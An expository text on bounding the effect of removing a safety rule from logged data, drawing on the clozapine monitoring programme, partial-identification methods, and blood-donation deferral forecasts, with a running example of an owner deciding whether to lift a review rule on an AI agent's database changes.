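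Early evidence for the tests came from comparing outcomes before and after their introduction. According to the FDA's briefing document for an advisory meeting (2024), 35% of the 112 cases of severe neutropenia reported worldwide by the end of 1986 were fatal. By August 1997, with weekly tests, 19 of 585 cases (3%) were fatal. The FDA attributes the fall to monitoring. Part of it may instead be due to regular tests finding cases that would have gone unnoticed, which lowers the share of known cases that are fatal.

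In 2015, the drug's manufacturers replaced six registries with a single programme, known as a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). Each time a pharmacy dispensed the drug, it was supposed to check first that the programme had an up-to-date blood count for the patient. Faults in the new system disrupted treatment, and the FDA suspended parts of the rule. The table shows which requirements the FDA enforced from each date.

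| Requirement | Nov 2015 | May 2016 | Feb 2019 | Nov 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient enrolled | no | yes | yes | no |
| A blood count on file | no | yes | yes | no |
| Prescriber and pharmacy certified | no | no | yes | no |
| Latest blood count up to date | no | no | no | no |

The programme never enforced the requirement for an up-to-date count. In August 2016, the manufacturers estimated that enforcing it would cut off 52% of patients. Farchione (2024), in *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products*, told the advisers that the programme had "never been fully implemented".

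This history includes several kinds of exception. The system that enforced the rule failed in 2015 and again in 2021, when a new operator took over. Certification began late. In March 2020, the FDA allowed doctors to skip tests if they had a compelling reason related to the pandemic.

The programme also had official exceptions for pharmacists. The FDA (2024) reported that 64,208 patients had received the drug through them. It gave this figure in a list of corrections, which withdrew the briefing document's claim that full enforcement could delay or stop treatment for over 45,000 patients a year. Pharmacists needed a current blood count to use the exceptions, so these patients' records cannot show what happens without tests.

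### Three studies of testing and harm

The FDA arranged studies with Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, with the health service for military veterans, and through Sentinel, its own network of insurance and medical records.

| Study | Testing in the first six months | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Brigham | Median of 2.1 tests per 30 days | 2.2 hospital stays for neutropenia per 1,000 patient-years in the first six months |
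| Veterans | About 70% of patients had at least 21 tests | Severe neutropenia in 0.4% of patients within a year |
| Sentinel | No recorded test in 16% to 22% of treatment courses | 8 cases of severe neutropenia per 1,000 patient-years in the first six months |

The Brigham researchers used insurance claims to study both testing and harm. Of 62,003 patients starting clozapine, 63% had a blood test in the month before. In the first six months, the typical patient had about two tests a month, half the number required, but testing was close to the schedule in the second year. To study harm, the researchers matched 16,873 patients on clozapine with as many on olanzapine, another antipsychotic, using 101 characteristics. Hospital stays with neutropenia as the main diagnosis were 12 times as common on clozapine in the first six months, though the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 94.

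The Brigham comparison estimates the risk of taking clozapine instead of olanzapine, but the FDA needed to know the risk of weaker enforcement. The study of harm did not record whether patients had followed the testing schedule. The FDA acknowledges that the study therefore could not show whether the hospital stays happened despite the tests or because patients had missed them.

The veterans' study followed 6,488 patients between 1999 and 2023 and had their actual blood counts. It found 32 cases of severe neutropenia during first courses of treatment, or 25 after doctors reviewed the records. The rate was 9.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years in the first three months and about 1 after the first year. At the advisory meeting, Cynthia LaCivita of the FDA reported that severe neutropenia was related to one death and possibly to another. The patients were mostly older men in a well-organised health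 service, with a median of 25 tests in the first six months, so the study provides little evidence about patients with few tests.

In the Sentinel data, the share of treatment courses with no recorded test in the first six months rose from 15.8% in 2010–2015 to 20.1% in 2015–2019 and 21.9% from 2020. Testing may have declined because enforcement weakened, but the insurance mix also changed. Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, paid for 87% of courses in the first period, 52% in the second and 64% in the third. Some of the missing tests probably took place, because insurance claims don't list tests that a hospital bills within a larger package. This could explain why so many courses lacked a recorded test even before 2015.

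The rate of harm in the Sentinel data is based on six cases in 2,223 treatment courses. The analysis could include only courses with complete test results, a small minority of the total. This excluded patients who had gone without tests, the ones most relevant to the question.

### What the lapses could show

The FDA was considering whether to stop requiring reports of blood counts while continuing to recommend the tests. From November 2021, pharmacies could already supply the drug without a reported count, but the official instructions still told doctors to test. Because these conditions were close to the proposed change, outcomes from that period would be the best evidence about it.

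The studies contained few such outcomes. The Sentinel courses began before 2020, and the Brigham data on hospital stays ended in 2022. The veterans' study continued until September 2023, but only 200 to 300 veterans start the drug each year. The slides from the meeting group the harms by how long patients had taken the drug, not by which requirements were in force.

The programme's own registry was less help than it should have been, because only 65% to 75% of patients were taking part from February 2023 and its data were unreliable. After the forms changed in November 2021, the number of patients with a result indicating severe neutropenia jumped from 176 in one reporting period to 5,467 in the next. Some staff had apparently entered counts in thousands, so a healthy count of 8,000 was recorded as 8.

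The blood tests also detect the harm they help prevent. Without a test, a patient can develop severe neutropenia and recover before anyone notices. A patient who dies of an infection at home may not appear in hospital data either. Recorded cases can therefore fall when testing lapses, even as actual cases rise.

Deaths are easier to count but very rare. Two deaths among 6,488 veterans give a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 11 deaths per 10,000 patients. If weaker enforcement doubled or tripled the death rate, a study of this size would probably not detect the increase.

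The testing schedule also has a cut-off at six months, when the recommended number of tests halves. Comparing patients just before and after this point could show how less testing affects people who have already taken clozapine for six months, but not how it would affect new patients, whose risk is much higher. Only 3,510 of the 6,488 veterans were still in the analysis of first courses at six months.

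The lapses do show that many patients still had tests when pharmacies did not demand the results. They also make a very large increase in deaths unlikely. The FDA's studies found few deaths even though patients had fewer tests than recommended, but the FDA said it could not determine how much the programme had reduced the risk.

### The vote and the end of the programme

The advisers met on 19 November 2024 and, according to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), voted 14 to 1 that safe use did not require doctors to report blood counts or pharmacies to check them. They also voted 14 to 1 that the programme's training was not necessary for safe use. Most members expected doctors to continue testing without the programme. Some thought a few patients would miss tests but considered this acceptable if more people could get the drug.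 About 148,000 people in the United States received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, while an estimated 814,000 to 1.2 million had schizophrenia that other drugs did not control.

Psychiatric News (2024) reported that one member, the epidemiologist Sascha Dublin, hoped for ways to support testing without "a punitive and technocratic approach". Healio (2024) identified the dissenter as Walter Dunn, a psychiatrist who treats veterans. He thought a simpler programme might have a role in the first 18 weeks, when the risk is greatest. His proposal fits the evidence from the veterans' study, and it would have kept the rule for the patients about whom the lapses provided the least information.

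On 24 February 2025, the FDA announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the programme or report test results before pharmacies supplied the drug. The programme ended on 13 June (Kuntz, 2025, *FDA Officially Eliminates Clozapine REMS*). In August, the FDA (2025) repeated that severe neutropenia could be fatal and that doctors should keep to the recommended testing schedule. *Clozapine Monitoring in the Post-REMS World* (Meyer and Rubio, 2025) argues for fewer tests after the early months, as do some experts in other countries. That is a different policy from ending enforcement, and evidence that doctors continue to test without enforcement cannot show what would happen if they tested less.

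The FDA stopped enforcing the requirements in November 2021, so their official end in June 2025 changed little for many patients. A comparison with the years before November 2021 would therefore show more of the rule's effect than a comparison of outcomes before and after June 2025, though the pandemic would complicate it. The analyst would need outcomes that are recorded whether or not a patient has blood tests, such as deaths and hospital stays for serious infections. The analyst would also have to separate existing patients from those who started clozapine because it had become easier to get, since their risks may differ.

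## Bounding the effect instead of estimating it

When past exceptions are too few or too unusual to give a usable estimate of p, the owner can still use the log to work out the lowest and highest possible values without the rule. These bounds need assumptions, as estimates do, but the owner can add the assumptions one at a time and see how much each narrows the range.

### Splitting the value in two

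Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the target policy's value into a part with support and a part without:

V(π) = Σ_supported Pr(x) π(a | x) q(x, a) + Σ_unsupported Pr(x) π(a | x) q(x, a).

The first sum covers the pairs of context and action that the logging policy sometimes produced. The log identifies this sum, and importance weighting estimates it without bias. For the agent, it is 0.98, all from test copies. The second sum covers direct changes to live databases and equals 0.02 × q(live, direct). Each standard estimator uses a single value for this sum. To find the bounds, the owner uses the lowest possible value and then the highest.

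### Bounds from the range of outcomes

The simplest bounds, which Khan and colleagues trace to a 1990 paper by the economist Charles Manski, use only the range of the outcome. If every outcome lies between ℓ and u, and the missing mass is D, the second sum lies between ℓD and uD. A direct change to a live database brings 1 unit at best and −4,999 at worst, so the bounds on the value without the rule are

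0.98 + 0.02 × (−4,999) = −99.00 and 0.98 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.00.

The value with the rule is 0.98, so removing the rule could gain at most 0.02 per request or lose as much as 99.98. Importance weighting gave both bounds earlier as estimates. It gave the lower one when an outage counted as zero and the upper one when a successful change counted as zero.

The bounds are D(u − ℓ) apart, which here is 0.02 × 5,000 = 100. The missing mass is small, so nearly all of this width comes from the severity of the harm. If an outage did only 1 unit of damage, the bounds would be 0.98 and 1.00, and the owner could remove the rule without knowing p. At 50 units per outage the lower bound would be 0, and at 500,000 units it would be −9,999. If the damage has no known limit, there is no lower bound.

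Manski's bounds always leave room for the possibility that the rule has no effect. The average outcome of a review lies somewhere between ℓ and u, and the blocked action could have exactly the same average. Hruza, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Bounds for Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Treatment Rules*, reach the same result for a different problem, in which doctors used both treatments but chose between them partly for reasons missing from the records. With a yes-or-no outcome, the bounds for a new treatment rule always include the average outcome under current care. (The paper gives their width as 1, but by its own formula the width is the share of patients whose actual treatment differed from the one the new rule recommends.)

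A longer log reduces the sampling error in each bound but does not bring the bounds closer together. With a million requests, the lower bound has a standard error of 0.7, because any error in the estimated share of live databases is multiplied by 5,000. With a hundred million, the standard error falls to 0.07, but the distance between the bounds stays at about 100.

### Limiting the probability of harm

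If the owner can't reduce the loss from an outage, the next option is to limit how often outages happen. If p is at most c, the value without the rule, 1 − 100p, lies between 1 − 100c and 1.00.

| Assumption about p | Bounds on the value without the rule | Compared with 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −99.00 to 1.00 | could be better or worse |
| At most 1 in 50 | −1.00 to 1.00 | could be better or worse |
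| At most 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 to 1.00 | could be better or worse |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 to 1.00 | better |
| Between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 to 0.95 | worse |

A cap of 1 in 1,000 makes the range a thousand times narrower, but the range still contains 0.98. A cap can justify removing the rule only if the cap is at or below the break-even rate of 1 in 5,000. To justify keeping the rule, the owner needs a minimum for p above that rate.

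The cap has to come from outside the log. The 150 emergency changes by senior staff support, at best, a cap of about 1 in 50, the second row of the table. If a lower cap is an engineer's opinion, the owner should record it as an opinion.

### A rule with a threshold

If the log records more about each database, the owner can use the outcomes of direct changes to similar ones. Suppose the rule sends a change to review only when more than 1,000 users depend on the database. The agent changes all the others directly, and 1 in 10,000 direct changes to those with close to 1,000 users causes an outage. An outage still costs 5,000 units, so the break-even rate is still 2 in 10,000.

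One possible assumption is *monotonicity*, that the risk never falls as the number of users grows. Every blocked change then has an outage rate of at least 1 in 10,000, so on average it is worth at most 0.5 units instead of 1. Monotonicity usually puts no upper limit on the rate, because people write rules to block the cases they consider more dangerous, and the log covers only the safer ones. It can therefore support keeping such a rule but not removing it. For example, if the rate just below the threshold were 3 in 10,000, every blocked change would lose more than it saved on average.

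*Smoothness* limits the rate in both directions. Suppose the outage rate can change by at most 1 in 10,000 for every further 1,000 users:

| Users | Lowest outage rate per 10,000 | Highest outage rate per 10,000 | Average outcome of a direct change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1,500 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 3 | −0.50 to 1 |
| 11,000 | 0 | 11 | −4.50 to 1 |

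At 3,000 users, the outage rate is between 0 and 3 in 10,000, and the break-even rate falls within that range. Assuming monotonicity raises the lower bound to 1 in 10,000, which is still below break-even. But under the same assumption, the rate cannot exceed break-even at up to 2,000 users, so the owner could raise the threshold to 2,000 without an expected loss.

If the blocked requests make up 2% of the total and their databases have 3,000 users on average, removing the rule entirely would change the value by between −0.01 and 0.02 per request. The range of outcomes alone allowed a loss of up to 99.98. Assuming smoothness removes nearly all of that uncertainty, but we still can't tell whether removing the rule would help.

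The calculation treats the rate at the threshold as known, but the owner has to estimate it. If 10 of 100,000 direct changes to databases just below the threshold caused outages, the 95% interval for the rate there would run from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 10,000. Using the upper end of that interval would raise the highest possible rate at 3,000 users from 3 to 3.8 in 10,000. The example also assumes that every outage costs the same, although those affecting more users would probably cost more.

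### Smoothness with many variables

With several facts about each case, the analyst has to define a distance d(x, x′) between two contexts. The smoothness assumption is then the *Lipschitz condition*:

|q(x, a) − q(x′, a)| ≤ L × d(x, x′).

The average outcome of an action can differ between two contexts by at most L times d, the distance between them. In the threshold example, d is the difference in thousands of users, and L is 0.5 units, or one ten-thousandth of the cost of an outage. In the original example, which has only test copies and live databases, this condition only caps p.

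Khan and colleagues first fit an outcome model q̂ to the supported cases. To find the lower bound, they give each case i a number tᵢ, a possible average outcome of the blocked action in that context. They choose these numbers to minimise

(1/n) Σ_{i unsupported} π(a | xᵢ) tᵢ

subject to

- |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ L × d(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of cases;
- tᵢ = q̂(xᵢ, a) for every supported case.

Maximising the same sum gives the upper bound. Both problems are *linear programs*, meaning that the quantity to optimise and all the constraints are linear. General software can solve them, but every pair of cases adds a constraint. In the worst case, the work grows with the fifth power of n, so ten times as many cases could take 100,000 times as long.

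This problem has a much quicker solution, because constraints between two blocked cases turn out to be redundant. Take a supported database A and two blocked ones, B and C. The known outcome for A limits the outcome for C directly. It also limits the outcome for B, which in turn limits the outcome for C. But the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C is never less than the distance from A to C. The limit that goes through B can therefore never be tighter than the direct one. Only the supported cases matter, and the solution for each blocked case is

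tᵢ = max_{j supported} [q̂(xⱼ, a) − L × d(xᵢ, xⱼ)].

For the upper bound, the analyst takes the smallest value of q̂(xⱼ, a) + L × d(xᵢ, xⱼ). The amount of computation grows only with the square of n. The shortcut still works if the analyst also limits the range of outcomes, as in the table above, where no outage rate falls below zero. In general it fails if the analyst assumes both smoothness and monotonicity, because blocked cases can then limit each other's possible outcomes.

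As the log grows, the estimated bounds converge to the narrowest ones the assumptions allow, which statisticians call *sharp*. Convergence can be very slow because the analyst must estimate the average outcome accurately at individual points. At the rate Khan and colleagues derive, halving the typical error takes about 8 times as much data with one variable and about 1,000 times as much with eight. Khan and colleagues also prove that no other method could do substantially better.

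### Tests on news articles and yeast proteins

Khan and colleagues tested the method by loosening an artificial rule. They used data from one hour in May 2009, when Yahoo's front page showed randomly chosen articles to 16,628 visitors. They discarded some visits to imitate a rule under which visitors with a score of 0.5 or less on one characteristic could see only the more promising half of the articles. That left 10,086 visits, from which they estimated how often visitors would click if the rule's cutoff were lower. They then compared the results with the original random data.

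| New threshold | Visits with missing support | Reduction in width compared with Manski's bounds, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |

The outcome model alone predicted too many clicks, and its error grew as the rule loosened. The smoothness bounds also widened, and for the larger values of L they always overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the random data. The worst possible outcome in this test was that a visitor did not click, so its outcomes were much less extreme than the agent's.

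The second test used 1,299 records of yeast proteins in four classes. Each action was a guess at the class, with a reward of 1 if it was right. The target policy drew its guesses at random from a fitted model's probabilities, and the logging policy did the same but never guessed a class the model gave a probability below 5%. The table shows how often the bounds contained the true value, allowing an error of 0.01.

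| L | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No limit (Manski's bounds) | 75% | 96% | 99% |

Even Manski's bounds, whose assumption is true here by construction, missed the value a quarter of the time with 1,000 records, because of sampling error. With L = 1 or 2, the linear program usually had no solution in the largest samples, because the fitted model was already steeper among the supported cases than L allowed. The researchers counted the lack of a solution as a failure. The bounds with L = 5 did well, but that assumption is so weak that two records place no limit on each other if they differ by 0.2 on one of the eight characteristics, each of which runs from 0 to 1.

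Khan and colleagues suggest that analysts decide what the policy has to achieve, find the largest L at which the bounds guarantee it, and then judge whether the outcome is really that smooth. They advise against choosing a single value of L in advance. In the Yahoo data, a threshold of 0.3 guaranteed a click rate of at least 4.5% if L was no more than 0.5. For the agent, direct changes to databases with 3,000 users are sure to be worthwhile only if the outage rate rises by no more than 0.5 in 10,000 for each additional 1,000 users.

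### Rules placed where the risk jumps

The data can show that L is too small, as they did for the yeast proteins, but they cannot show that it is large enough. Khan and colleagues warn that the outcome may be much less smooth where support is missing, so the steepest slope among the supported cases is only a minimum for L.

This matters especially for rules, because people often set a rule's threshold where they expect a sudden change. For example, if databases with more than 1,000 users run on different servers, the outage rate could jump from 1 in 10,000 just below the threshold to 20 in 10,000 just above it. The owner would still calculate an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 at 3,000 users.

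The owner can include a possible jump, J, as a separate assumption. The highest possible rate at 3,000 users is then 3 in 10,000 plus J. A jump of only 1 in 10,000 would bring databases just above the threshold up to the break-even rate, so the argument for raising the threshold to 2,000 would fail. Nobody could rule out such a small jump from general knowledge of databases.

It therefore helps to find out why the threshold is 1,000. If the people who set it chose that number because reviewers could handle only a limited number of requests, a jump at exactly that point would be a coincidence. If they chose it after a bad outage on a database with 1,100 users, or because larger databases use different equipment, the smoothness assumption is hard to defend.

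The analyst also has to justify the choice of distance. Two databases with the same number of users may differ in age, software and traffic, and any of these could affect the risk more than the number of users does. Including every recorded variable in the distance makes the bounds very wide, because most cases are far apart when there are many variables.

### Changes to a quantity

Some rules limit a quantity, such as the dose of a drug, instead of forbidding an action. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) extends smoothness bounds to policies that change each case's quantity by a formula, such as cutting everyone's exposure to a pesticide by 20%. If the new value has no support in the data, the bounds are the average outcome at the nearest value that does, plus or minus L times the distance between the two values.

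Khan and colleagues use all the supported values, which can give narrower bounds. But the simpler form lets Koo and colleagues calculate confidence intervals that include sampling error, which the earlier paper had left as an open problem. To do this, they have to move each comparison point slightly inside the supported region, because the nearest supported values all lie exactly on its edge, where there are practically no data.

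In the researchers' simulations of a 30% cut, the standard method extrapolated from its fitted model as if support were complete. Its 95% intervals contained the true value between 60% and 98% of the time, depending on the design, and coverage did not steadily improve with larger samples. The new intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time in every setting reported, but their coverage fell to 93% when the researchers deliberately set L to a quarter of its correct value.

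They then applied the method to 259 women in California to estimate how lower pesticide exposure would affect high blood pressure. Cutting all seven classes of pesticide by up to 20% kept at least 97% of the women within the range of the data. Cutting only neonicotinoids, a class of insecticide, put a quarter of them outside it at a 5% reduction and nearly half at 20%. Exposures to several of the pesticides rise and fall together, so few women had low exposure to one and high exposure to the others. Checking each pesticide separately could miss this gap.

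The standard method found a benefit from cutting neonicotinoids at every level of reduction. Koo and colleagues allowed the probability of high blood pressure to change by up to 15 percentage points for each standard deviation of distance, about as much as the fitted model varied within the data. For reductions of 5% or more, their intervals were consistent with no effect. The benefit at larger reductions therefore depended on the model's predictions for combinations of exposures that hardly any of the women had.

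### Bounds for a series of decisions

Koo and colleagues leave series of decisions to future work. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Alvarez and Ferrando, 2026) handles them without a smoothness assumption. For each situation s and action a at step t, it defines a set Qₜ(s, a) of possible probability distributions over the next situation. If the log contains the action in that situation, and no unrecorded factor influenced the choice, the set contains only one distribution. If the log never contains the action in that situation, the set contains every distribution over the next situations that the analyst considers possible.

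They then work backwards from the last step. If the policy takes action a in situation s, the lowest possible value is

V̲ₜ(s) = min_{q in Qₜ(s, a)} Σ_{s′} q(s′) V̲ₜ₊₁(s′),

and a maximum in place of the minimum gives the highest. Alvarez and Ferrando prove that the resulting bounds are sharp, even when unrecorded factors influence both the action and the next situation, provided that those factors have no further direct effect on later steps. They treat the distribution of the data as known exactly, so their bounds do not include sampling error.

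One of their examples has a million hypothetical HIV patients, who may receive treatment at each of two visits. An unrecorded factor may influence the first treatment decision. If every patient received treatment at both visits, the average count of CD4 immune cells would lie between 140.1 and 156.4 per cubic millimetre. The average under any of the other three fixed schedules could not exceed 134.9, so treating everyone twice is the best of the four despite the uncertainty. But every action in the example has support, so the width of the range comes entirely from the unrecorded factor. The possible averages after the first visit are also close together, at 130 and 163 for patients who receive both treatments, so even the worst case is not disastrous.

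For the agent, the second step would be its response to an outage, which is also missing from the log. Return to the original rule, which blocks direct changes to all live databases, and suppose an outage costs 100 units if the agent undoes the change at once, but 5,000 if it tries to repair the damage with further changes. A direct change that causes an outage then has an outcome between −4,999 and −99. One that succeeds has an outcome of 1. If p is at most 1 in 1,000, the lowest average outcome of a direct change is

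0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−4,999) = −4,

and the value without the rule lies between 0.90 and 1.00, as before. If the owner could establish that the agent always undoes the change, the lowest average outcome would rise to 0.90 and the value would lie between 0.998 and 1.00. The owner could then remove the rule with p still unknown, as long as the cap on p held. To find out how the agent responds, the owner could cause outages deliberately on copies of live databases, while the rule continued to protect the real ones.

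## Predicting the effect from models and from other places

The owner could measure one step between a direct change and its cost by causing outages on copies. If they can also measure the other steps, or find their rates in someone else's records, they can estimate p by multiplying the rates. Each step may be common enough to count even if nobody has ever seen the whole sequence.

### Multiplying along a chain

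Suppose a direct change takes down a live database only if the agent makes a fault, the automatic checks miss it, and the fault then stops the database. In that case

p = Pr(fault) × Pr(missed | fault) × Pr(outage | missed fault).

As in the front-door example, the log supplies the first rate from faults on test copies. The other two have to come from elsewhere:

| Step | Source of the rate | Count | Rate |
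|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a fault | Its changes to test copies | 490 of 980,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| The checks miss it | Faults that engineers planted on purpose | 40 of 100 | 2 in 5 |
| The fault causes an outage | Another company's records | 5 of 20 | 1 in 4 |

The product is 1 in 20,000. This is a quarter of the break-even rate, so the estimate favours removing the rule.

*Monte Carlo simulation* shows how uncertain the product is. A computer randomly draws a plausible value for each rate, multiplies the three values, and repeats this thousands of times. With a Beta distribution for each row of counts, the middle 95% of products range from about 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 10,000. Most of this spread comes from the 20 cases in the last row, so counting more faults on test copies would hardly narrow it.

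The whole interval is below break-even, but it accounts only for sampling error from the small counts. Each rate must also hold for the cases that got past the previous step. Planted faults may be easier to catch than the agent's own, and if the checks miss four in five of the agent's faults, p doubles. The faults that escape the checks may also be subtle and do the most damage.

A chain also leaves out any way of causing harm that nobody thought of. For example, a correct change can stop the database by locking a table that many customers are using. This would never happen on a test copy, which has no customers. If 1 in 3,000 direct changes did this on a live database, p would be about 1 in 2,600, nearly twice the break-even rate.

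### Borrowing a rate

The owner might skip the chain if another company already lets a similar agent change live databases directly. That company's outage rate applies here only under conditions much like those for reading an effect from a log:

- The action and the outcome mean the same thing in both places.
- Both sets of records include everything that affects the risk and differs between the two companies.
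- The other company has cases of every kind that occurs here.
- The other company's records identify its own rate. If its engineers let the agent change only the databases they considered safe, the rate will be too low.

If z stands for the recorded characteristics of a live database, the estimate is then

p = Σ_z Pr_here(z) × Pr_there(outage | direct change, z).

Suppose the other company had 5 outages in 100,000 changes to small databases and 10 in 10,000 changes to large ones. Its overall rate is about 1 in 7,300, which would favour removing the rule. But if half of the live databases here are large, the formula gives

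½ × 1/20,000 + ½ × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 1,900,

which favours keeping it. If the other company had no large databases, its records would have the same gap as the owner's log.

### The ban on blood donation

Researchers made forecasts of this kind about blood donation by men who have sex with men (MSM). Several countries then relaxed their rules, so the forecasts can be compared with what happened.

The rules date from the early years of AIDS. In 1982, American doctors diagnosed the disease in people who had received blood transfusions. Donor testing did not become widespread until 1985, so blood services tried to exclude people at high risk by questioning them. *An instrument of screening criteria to assess individualized high-risk sexual behavior* dates the indefinite American ban on MSM donors to September 1985. According to Gahan, Seed and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived risk of HIV transmission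 by blood transfusion*, such bans were routine internationally until 2000. Australia then became the first country to adopt a nationwide 12-month deferral, which let a man give blood a year after he last had sex with another man.

Records of accepted donors could not show how common HIV would be in donations from the men the ban excluded. This missing information mattered less as tests improved. Modern tests detect nearly all established infections but can miss one in its first days, known as the window period. Gahan and colleagues estimated this period at 5.4 to 8.5 days for Australian blood screening. A man who has waited 12 months is long past it, so if everyone followed the rule and the tests never failed, a lifetime ban would be almost no safer than a 12-month deferral.

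### How the forecasts worked

Mosselmans, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of donor exclusion criteria on blood safety and volume of donations*, reviewed 14 modelling studies published between 2003 and 2022. All of them estimated the *residual risk*, the probability that a donation with HIV gets through screening and enters the blood supply. The models combined up to three sources of risk, which we can write as

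residual risk = I × w + P × (f + e).

I is the incidence, in new infections per donor per year, and w is the window period in years. P is the prevalence, the share of donors with an established infection. f is the probability that the test misses such an infection, and e is the probability that laboratory staff release the donation by mistake. With an incidence of 2.62 per 100,000 a year and a window of four and a half days, the first term is about 0.32 per million donations.

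To forecast the effect of relaxing the rule, the researchers also needed to know how many MSM would start giving blood, how common HIV was among them, and how many donors would ignore the new rule. O'Brien, Grégoire and colleagues (2020), in *HIV residual risk in Canada under a three-month deferral*, took these inputs from donor monitoring, surveys and published studies. Their most likely scenario left compliance unchanged, and their optimistic one halved non-compliance.

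Whether the forecast is for more risk or less can depend on compliance. Suppose 0.2% of donations come from men who break the rule, and each of these donations is 50 times as likely as any other to carry undetected HIV. These donations then account for about 9% of the total risk. If a milder rule led half of these men to comply, the total would fall by about 4.5%, but if it doubled the number of men who break the rule, the total would rise by about 9%. Mosselmans and colleagues say it is unclear whether shorter deferrals change compliance.

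Ginsberg, Shinar and colleagues (2016), in *Should Men who have sex with Men be allowed to donate blood in Israel?*, lacked the data for a full model, so they used estimates from England and Wales, Canada and the United States of how the length of the deferral affects donations by MSM. MSM made up 3.5%, 4.5% and 6% of men in those places, respectively, and the researchers rescaled the estimates to an Israeli share of 3%. Rescaling corrects for the size of the group but not for any difference in how willing its members are to give blood. Mosselmans and colleagues gave this study's inputs 0 points out of 6.

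Across the plausible scenarios in the 14 studies, relaxing the rule added between 0.001 and 0.12 HIV-positive units per million donations. With about 17 million donations a year in the World Health Organization's European region, that is at most about two more units a year. The same increases can sound much worse as percentages. One model predicted a 300% increase from ending a three-month deferral, which amounted to 0.04 more units per million.

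### Forecasts and outcomes

Nobody could check such forecasts by counting infected patients, because at the risk estimated for the United Kingdom under the lifetime ban, only about one infected unit would get through every five years. Researchers instead compared the predicted and actual numbers of HIV-positive men who came to give blood, which tests an earlier step in the forecasts. Mosselmans and colleagues describe a 2016 comparison covering six models and the experience of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. All six models had predicted a larger increase than occurred.

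Davison, Gregoire and colleagues (2019), in *Changing the deferral for men who have sex with men*, extended the finding to eight published models, each of which had predicted more added risk than researchers later observed. They combined two existing models into a revised one and ran it with five assumptions about compliance:

| | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the rule | Lifetime ban to 12 months | 5 years to 12 months |
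| Risk per million donations before the change (95% interval) | 0.102 (0.050 to 0.172) | 0.050 (0.00003 to 0.122) |
| Predicted change in risk | 27.8% decrease to 47.6% increase | 30.2% decrease to tenfold increase |
| Observed change in risk | 0.9% decrease | 47.0% decrease |

The British result was within the predicted range, but the range was so wide that it included both a rise and a fall in risk. The Canadian result was outside the range, and safer than predicted. The revised model correctly predicted that the risk would stay low in both countries.

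This was an easier test than a real forecast, because Davison and colleagues built the model after both countries had changed their rules. They also calculated the observed changes by putting the HIV rates recorded after the rule change into the same model, rather than by counting infected units. The comparison therefore would not have revealed some errors in the model, such as a wrong window period.

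### Which inputs were wrong

Davison and colleagues judged the structure of the earlier models sound, so the inputs are the most likely source of error. They asked especially for better estimates of incidence among people likely to give blood. A model that uses the HIV rate for all MSM will overstate the risk if those who donate have a lower rate. Suppose newly eligible men provide 0.2% of donations. If each of their donations is 50 times as risky as the average, the total risk rises by about 10%, but if each is 5 times as risky, it rises by 0.8%.

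The number of new donors does not explain the British error. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that British researchers had forecast that 2,679 of about 2 million donations would come from men who have sex with men. In 2014, 3,126 of 1.9 million did, so the forecast was too low.

Mosselmans and colleagues suggest that recent models overestimated the risk because they left out pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), drugs that prevent HIV infection and have reduced new infections among men who have sex with men in rich countries. Leaving out PrEP can't explain the errors for Australia after 2000, because it was not yet in use. In the sensitivity analyses of the 14 studies, the risk estimates depended mainly on HIV rates, compliance and the length of the window period, and test errors made little difference.

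### What monitoring found

The table shows HIV among donors before and after several of the changes. The Australian counts cover donations by men and come from *Is Having Sex with Other Men a Risk Factor for Transfusion-Transmissible Infections* (De Buck, Dieltjens and colleagues, 2015). The counts for the first Canadian change, to a five-year deferral, are sums of yearly figures from MDedge. The American figures are new infections per 100,000 person-years among first-time donors. Those for the first change come from Grebe, Busch and colleagues (2020), and those for the second from *Current advances in 2025* (Saifee, Andrews and colleagues, 2026).

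| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, to 12 months (2000) | 16 in 2,106,350 donations | 13 in 2,592,473 donations |
| Canada, to 5 years (2013) | 12 in 3,497,902 donations | 7 in 1,823,169 donations |
| United States, to 12 months (2015) | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| United States, to 3 months (2020) | 2.82 | 1.88 |

None of these comparisons found a significant increase, but the counts are too small to rule one out. The 95% interval for the Australian rate after the change runs from 0.32 to 1.37 times the rate before it. The same calculation for Canada gives roughly 0.4 to 2.8 times. Grebe and colleagues monitored four large American blood services for 15 months before the change and two years after it. Incidence among men rose by 0.93 per 100,000, but the interval runs from a fall of 1.74 to a rise of 3.58. The upper end exceeds the rate among first-time donors before the change.

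Saifee and colleagues also cite an analysis of about 60% of the American blood supply, in which HIV incidence fell after 2020 from 2.22 to 1.03 per 100,000 person-years, and the estimated window-period risk fell from 0.45 to 0.23 per million donations. These falls do not show that a shorter deferral makes blood safer, because PrEP was spreading and the rule changed during the pandemic. If incidence would have fallen to 0.80 under the old rule, the shorter deferral would have raised it by 29%, and the monitoring would still have shown a fall.

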